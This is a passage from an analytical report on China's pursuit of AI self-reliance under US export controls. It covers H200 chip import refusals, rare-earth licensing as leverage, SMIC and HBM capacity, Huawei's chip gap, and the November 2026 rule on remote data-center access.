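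The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kress said the company had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) implies that an eight-chip server cost roughly 2 million yuan a year earlier, or about $37,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy around 65,000 chips, which is much closer to several deliveries of 10,000 than to a stockpile of 600,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the stockpile figure may be too high.

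When Beijing refuses American chips that Chinese companies want, the most direct benefit is that some of their orders go to Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic suppliers. Refusal also limits reliance on Nvidia's software tools. Most AI developers write their programs with these tools, and the more they write, the more work it takes to switch to another chip. Refusal also protects companies from sudden changes in American policy. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer, and a company that had planned its data centers around the H200 would have been short of chips when Nvidia stopped shipping it. Finally, American officials gain little by threatening to withdraw licenses that China barely uses.

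AI companies now bear the costs. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. Some buyers turned to intermediaries and indirect routes. Companies can also rent computing power abroad, but CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) reports that a US rule announced in November 2026 requires a license for large volumes. Keeping out the H200 has not ended demand for Nvidia's chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of its less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion. If Beijing lets those in, the companies will still depend on Nvidia, but for weaker chips.

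Beijing accepted a shortage to give domestic suppliers more business, which looks more like the broad import substitution that Garcia Herrero predicted than insurance against a cutoff. If it had wanted only insurance, it might have bought as many H200s as it could while the license lasted, much as Huawei stockpiled chips before its cutoff in 2020. The exception for training shows that Beijing will still allow imports where Chinese chips would hold its companies back the most.

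### Rare earths as leverage

The 15th plan also promises to "continuously strengthen competitive advantages in rare earths," in a section about making supply chains more resilient. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep the magnets in electric motors working at high temperatures.

In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China's commerce ministry began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Exporters have to state who will use the material and for what, and the ministry can take 45 working days to decide. Officials can use the licenses to speed up or slow down supplies to particular countries and companies without banning exports, and they learn from the applications who needs what. In May 2025 China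 exported about three-quarters less magnet material than a year earlier, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week.

China used its control over rare earths to regain access to foreign chip-design software. In late May, Washington had told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling the software to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up rare-earth licenses, and the US lifted the software restrictions in early July.

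In October 2025 the ministry announced much broader controls. They covered five more rare earths and some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. The ministry would review uses in advanced chipmaking case by case. The controls on foreign-made goods resembled the 2020 US rule on foreign-made chips for Huawei. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. At the end of the month he met Xi in South Korea, and China suspended the new controls for a year but kept the April licensing system. In return, the US suspended for a year a rule that extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and cut its fentanyl-related tariff from 20 to 10 percent.

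The gains in 2026 are less clear. The easing of H200 licenses in January followed these negotiations, but AsiaOne also points to months of lobbying by Nvidia. Beijing then turned away most of the chips, so they were probably not what it most wanted. The threat of withholding rare earths also didn't stop Washington from tightening other controls. In May, US guidance required licenses for advanced AI chips going to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to People's Daily Online, and the rule on overseas data centers followed in November.

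China has also used such controls when its own supplies hadn't been cut off first. Japan's prime minister had said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. In January 2026, China punished Japan for the statement by banning exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses, including some rare earths) to Japan's military and to buyers who might strengthen it. The defensive reading of Xi's 2020 speech doesn't cover punishing a political statement.

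### Draft controls on AI technology

On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. The list also includes chip design, according to CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026). The draft would restrict the transfer of technology more than the sale of services. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites, apps and programming interfaces, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026).

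The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls are not final, but exporters must already register the listed technologies in advance until the final list comes into force, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

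The exemptions make sense because Chinese companies have won many foreign users by letting them download models. They also limit Beijing's leverage, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it after China stops releasing new ones, whereas a carmaker uses up its magnets and has to buy more. The controls would give Beijing more power over technology that Chinese companies have not yet released, and over foreign customers who use Chinese models as an online service.

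## Has it made China's AI less exposed to US controls?

China makes more of its own AI hardware than it did in 2020, but its AI companies still depend heavily on foreign chipmaking equipment, memory and chips. Data centers need AI chips, AI chips need advanced factories and fast memory, and the factories need specialized equipment. A cutoff at one layer limits everything above it, so strength in one layer can't make up for weakness in another. If self-reliance is a matter of degree, as Segal argues, it has to be measured separately at each layer.

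### The 70 percent target

The best-known target was for China to make 70 percent of the chips it uses by 2025. Writers usually attribute it to Made in China 2025, although that plan set the figure for core components and basic materials in general. An industry estimate put the actual share at about 16 percent in 2021, and the research firm TechInsights estimated about 23 percent for 2023. The outlook is better for AI chips, where TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would have half of China's market in 2026.

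These percentages measure different things. The general estimates divide the value of chips made in China by the value of chips bought there, so they include chips that Samsung, SK Hynix and other foreign companies make in China. Chinese-owned companies supplied only about 7 percent of the Chinese market in 2021. TrendForce's figure covers domestic suppliers of a single product, and a supplier counts as domestic even if its chips contain foreign memory or come from a factory full of foreign machines.

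### Equipment and factories

Chinese industry reports put the domestic share of manufacturing equipment, usually measured as a share of Chinese factories' equipment spending, at about 35 percent in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier. But the share varies widely by type of machine, and a factory needs every type. Chinese companies sell many etching and cleaning tools but almost no advanced lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced working chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) say China probably won't produce the lithography machines it needs for the densest chips until after 2030.

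Foreign machines already in China keep working after a ban, as long as their owners can get parts and service. Equipment controls therefore limit how fast China can add advanced capacity more than they reduce what it already has.

China relies mainly on SMIC for advanced production, which means making chips at roughly the 7-nanometer level or finer. SMIC has almost no spare capacity. It used 97.3 percent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7 percent in the second, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). SMIC calculates this by dividing the number of wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) it produced by the number it estimates it could have produced. An analyst at Maybank puts current use at 98 percent.

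Those figures cover all of SMIC, and most of what it makes is not advanced. 凤凰网 calculates that SMIC earned about $1,008 per wafer, counted in the older 8-inch size. TSMC charges many times that for its most advanced wafers, even after adjusting for their larger area. Consumer electronics brought in 40.6 percent of SMIC's wafer revenue. AI is adding to SMIC's orders, but some of those orders are for simpler parts. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes co-chief executive Zhao Haijun on unexpectedly strong AI-related demand for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers.

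Chinese customers provided 90.8 percent of SMIC's revenue that quarter, so domestic circulation is working for the company. But its factories are full, so it couldn't quickly increase output in an emergency. To make many more AI processors, SMIC would have to install new lines or turn away other customers.

### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside an AI processor to supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. The natural measure of self-reliance would be the share of HBM in Chinese AI chips that comes from Chinese companies, but Huawei and its suppliers don't publish the numbers needed to calculate it.

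CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has made progress in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Information reports in *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* that in August 2026 the company began producing small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, had started mass production of HBM3E in 2024. Hess (2026) reports in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that by late October CXMT was planning to begin regular production even though only 20 to 30 percent of its output worked. A company with access to plentiful imports would have little reason to start at such a low yield.

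Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume by late November. Huawei sells AI chips with HBM under its own name but has not said who makes it. The HBM may come from a Chinese factory, from stock bought before the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, or from a mix of sources. Until Huawei identifies the maker, its chips are weak evidence that China can produce HBM in volume.

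### AI chips and data centers

Nvidia had 55 percent of China's AI-chip market in 2025, according to Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, quoted in the Straits Times (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Market share can overstate Chinese suppliers' progress because their chips are slower. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, has about half the computing speed of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. If a data center bought equal numbers of the two, Huawei would supply half the chips but only about a third of the computing power.

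Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with roughly 6 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's B300 is about seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950. Accounting for both quantity and speed, they find that Huawei's chips will provide about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

In September 2026 Huawei presented an accelerated schedule for its next Ascend chips, which it aims to make seven times as fast over two generations. SMIC cannot fit transistors as tightly as TSMC, so Huawei needs other ways to make its chips faster. It plans to put more silicon into each chip and to design for less precise arithmetic, which lets the same silicon do more calculations. It will also connect thousands of chips in a single system, with 8,192 in one design and 15,488 in another. From 2030 it intends to stack layers of computing circuits vertically.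 Each method has drawbacks. Larger chips have more defects, for instance, and communication slows between distant chips in a very large system. Nvidia is improving too, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind it until 2030 in both speed and total output.

Huawei can't yet meet China's demand for its AI chips. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had put off selling them worldwide. This delays any attempt to make other countries depend on Chinese AI chips as they do on Chinese rare earths.

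The same gap appears in data centers. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centers, but it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye (2026) made this comparison from satellite images and public documents in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Chinese companies can spread work across many sites, so one data center is a poor guide to the national total. Not all of the capacity inside China runs on Chinese chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there.

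### A test of the hedge: the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies had gotten around the limits on importing chips by renting them abroad. The United States already required licenses to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, as the Commerce Department's export-control agency restated in May (BIS, 2026). But a Malaysian company could buy Nvidia chips for its own data center and sell computing time to a customer in Beijing.

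On November 16 the department announced a rule to stop this, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center abroad that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance," which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. To rent the equivalent of a million H100s without a license, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate data centers, each just under the limit.

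The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer is American-owned. It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories abroad. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

A hedge should limit the damage when a foreign supply stops. Wang estimates that overseas data centers provide roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. If the total is 100 and they lose all 30, domestic capacity has to grow from 70 back to 100:

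30 ÷ 70 ≈ 43 percent

The calculation assumes that Wang's estimate is right, that Washington grants no licenses, and that data centers obey the rule. If Chinese companies lost only half of their overseas capacity, domestic capacity would have to grow by about 21 percent to make up the loss. The calculation also assumes that a unit of computing power is as useful in China as abroad, which is optimistic when Huawei chips have to run software written for Nvidia's.

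The most important assumption is that demand does not grow. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that the overseas capacity available to Chinese companies would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If 1 million is 30 percent of the total, domestic capacity is about 2.3 million. Replacing 2.8 million would then require domestic capacity to grow by about 120 percent, on top of any growth Chinese companies already planned.

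If each of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes in 2026 equals half an H100, it will produce about 750,000 H100-equivalents that year. At that rate, even the smaller task of replacing 1 million H100-equivalents would take all of Huawei's production for sixteen months. Other customers are already waiting for those chips, including DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, which faces a wait of more than a year for the latest ones.

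The first reactions suggest that the hedge is incomplete. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned on November 18 that the company might need longer to develop a future version of its Hunyuan model, and said the rule "sets everyone back in China." A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might reduce its long-term target for data centers. Both companies have some reason to exaggerate, since a warning can excuse later delays and discourage Washington from going further. Stronger evidence comes from Kok and colleagues, who report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would have served ByteDance.

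Some companies are more exposed than others. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba own large data centers in China, while start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent capacity from these competitors. For the country as a whole, the outcome looks more like slower growth than a halt. The domestic 70 percent keeps running, so China comes close to meeting Xi's emergency standard for existing AI services, but falls well short for the larger models its companies want to train next.

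### Strong models, borrowed hardware

The best argument that China has escaped the controls is the quality of its AI models. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Brookings, a Washington research institution, judges that the best Chinese models are several months or more behind the best American ones. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months. Both lags are much shorter than Huawei's four-year lag in chips.

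The two gaps can coexist because many developers trained their models on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek reported training V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with US rules. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A fleet of a million H100-equivalents could supply that many chip-hours in less than three hours. Newer models need far more, but V3 shows that a country short of chips overall can still gather enough to train one excellent model.

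RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have less effect on a single training run than on a whole AI industry. Companies also need chips to test ideas that fail, to serve millions of users and to run AI agents for hours at a time. A shortage may first cause fewer experiments, slower service or higher prices, while the best model still scores well on tests.

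Some Chinese developers have also relied on American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. American companies are now trying to prevent this. Chinese models used abroad often run on American hardware, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. Open weights do give China some protection, because a developer can move a trained model to domestic chips, and it is easier to switch hardware for running a model than for training one.

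### Do the controls slow China or speed it up?

RAND argues that the controls have substantially slowed China's progress in AI and semiconductors, despite late and patchy enforcement. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wants Washington to tighten them and warns that looser rules would let China compete near the frontier by 2028. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees, arguing that tighter controls push China toward self-reliance and lose the US the chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. Both companies have money at stake, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

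Huang's first claim has good support. After the United States restricted exports, Huawei invested in its suppliers, Chinese factories tried domestic equipment, and Cambricon's sales rose sharply. The second claim is weaker, because China can stay dependent only if Beijing allows it. When Washington allowed sales of the H200 in 2026, Beijing kept most of them out. Industry observers quoted by Ma say the move to domestic chips is now irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, relaxing the controls would give Chinese companies more computing power without slowing their domestic suppliers much.

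It is harder to measure how much the controls have slowed China, because nobody can observe how it would have developed without them. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia measures the gap between the two companies, but does not show how much smaller it would be if Huawei had free access to TSMC and ASML. Lower spending explains some of the wider difference in computing power between Chinese and American companies. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese companies would probably have less computing power than American ones even if they could buy any chip they wanted.

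*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere, has a stronger design but measures how export controls affected American suppliers, not Chinese chipmakers. It compared suppliers whose Chinese customers came under the controls with suppliers that were not affected. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not target, and lost a combined $130 billion in market value. The study has no comparable group of Chinese chipmakers, so it can't show whether the loss of those suppliers held China's industry back or gave it new business.

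Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, projects computing power under two American policies. It compares the amount installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. Under the first policy, Washington lets Chinese companies rent through large American cloud providers. Under the second, it enforces the limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

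| US policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent to China through American providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Suppose Huang is completely right, and renting keeps Chinese chip output low while strict enforcement makes it grow fast. Based on the table, the American lead in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement would have produced a larger lead in 2027. If Chinese output grows at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both years. But Rhodium Group assumes the two growth rates and does not estimate how the controls affect them, which is the point in dispute.

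The United States would have about five times as much computing power as China under both the rental policy and strict enforcement with fast growth, but China would be more exposed to US controls under the rental policy. Chinese companies would then get much of their computing power from American providers, and Washington could cut it off. Under strict enforcement with fast growth, far more of their computing power would come from chips made in China.
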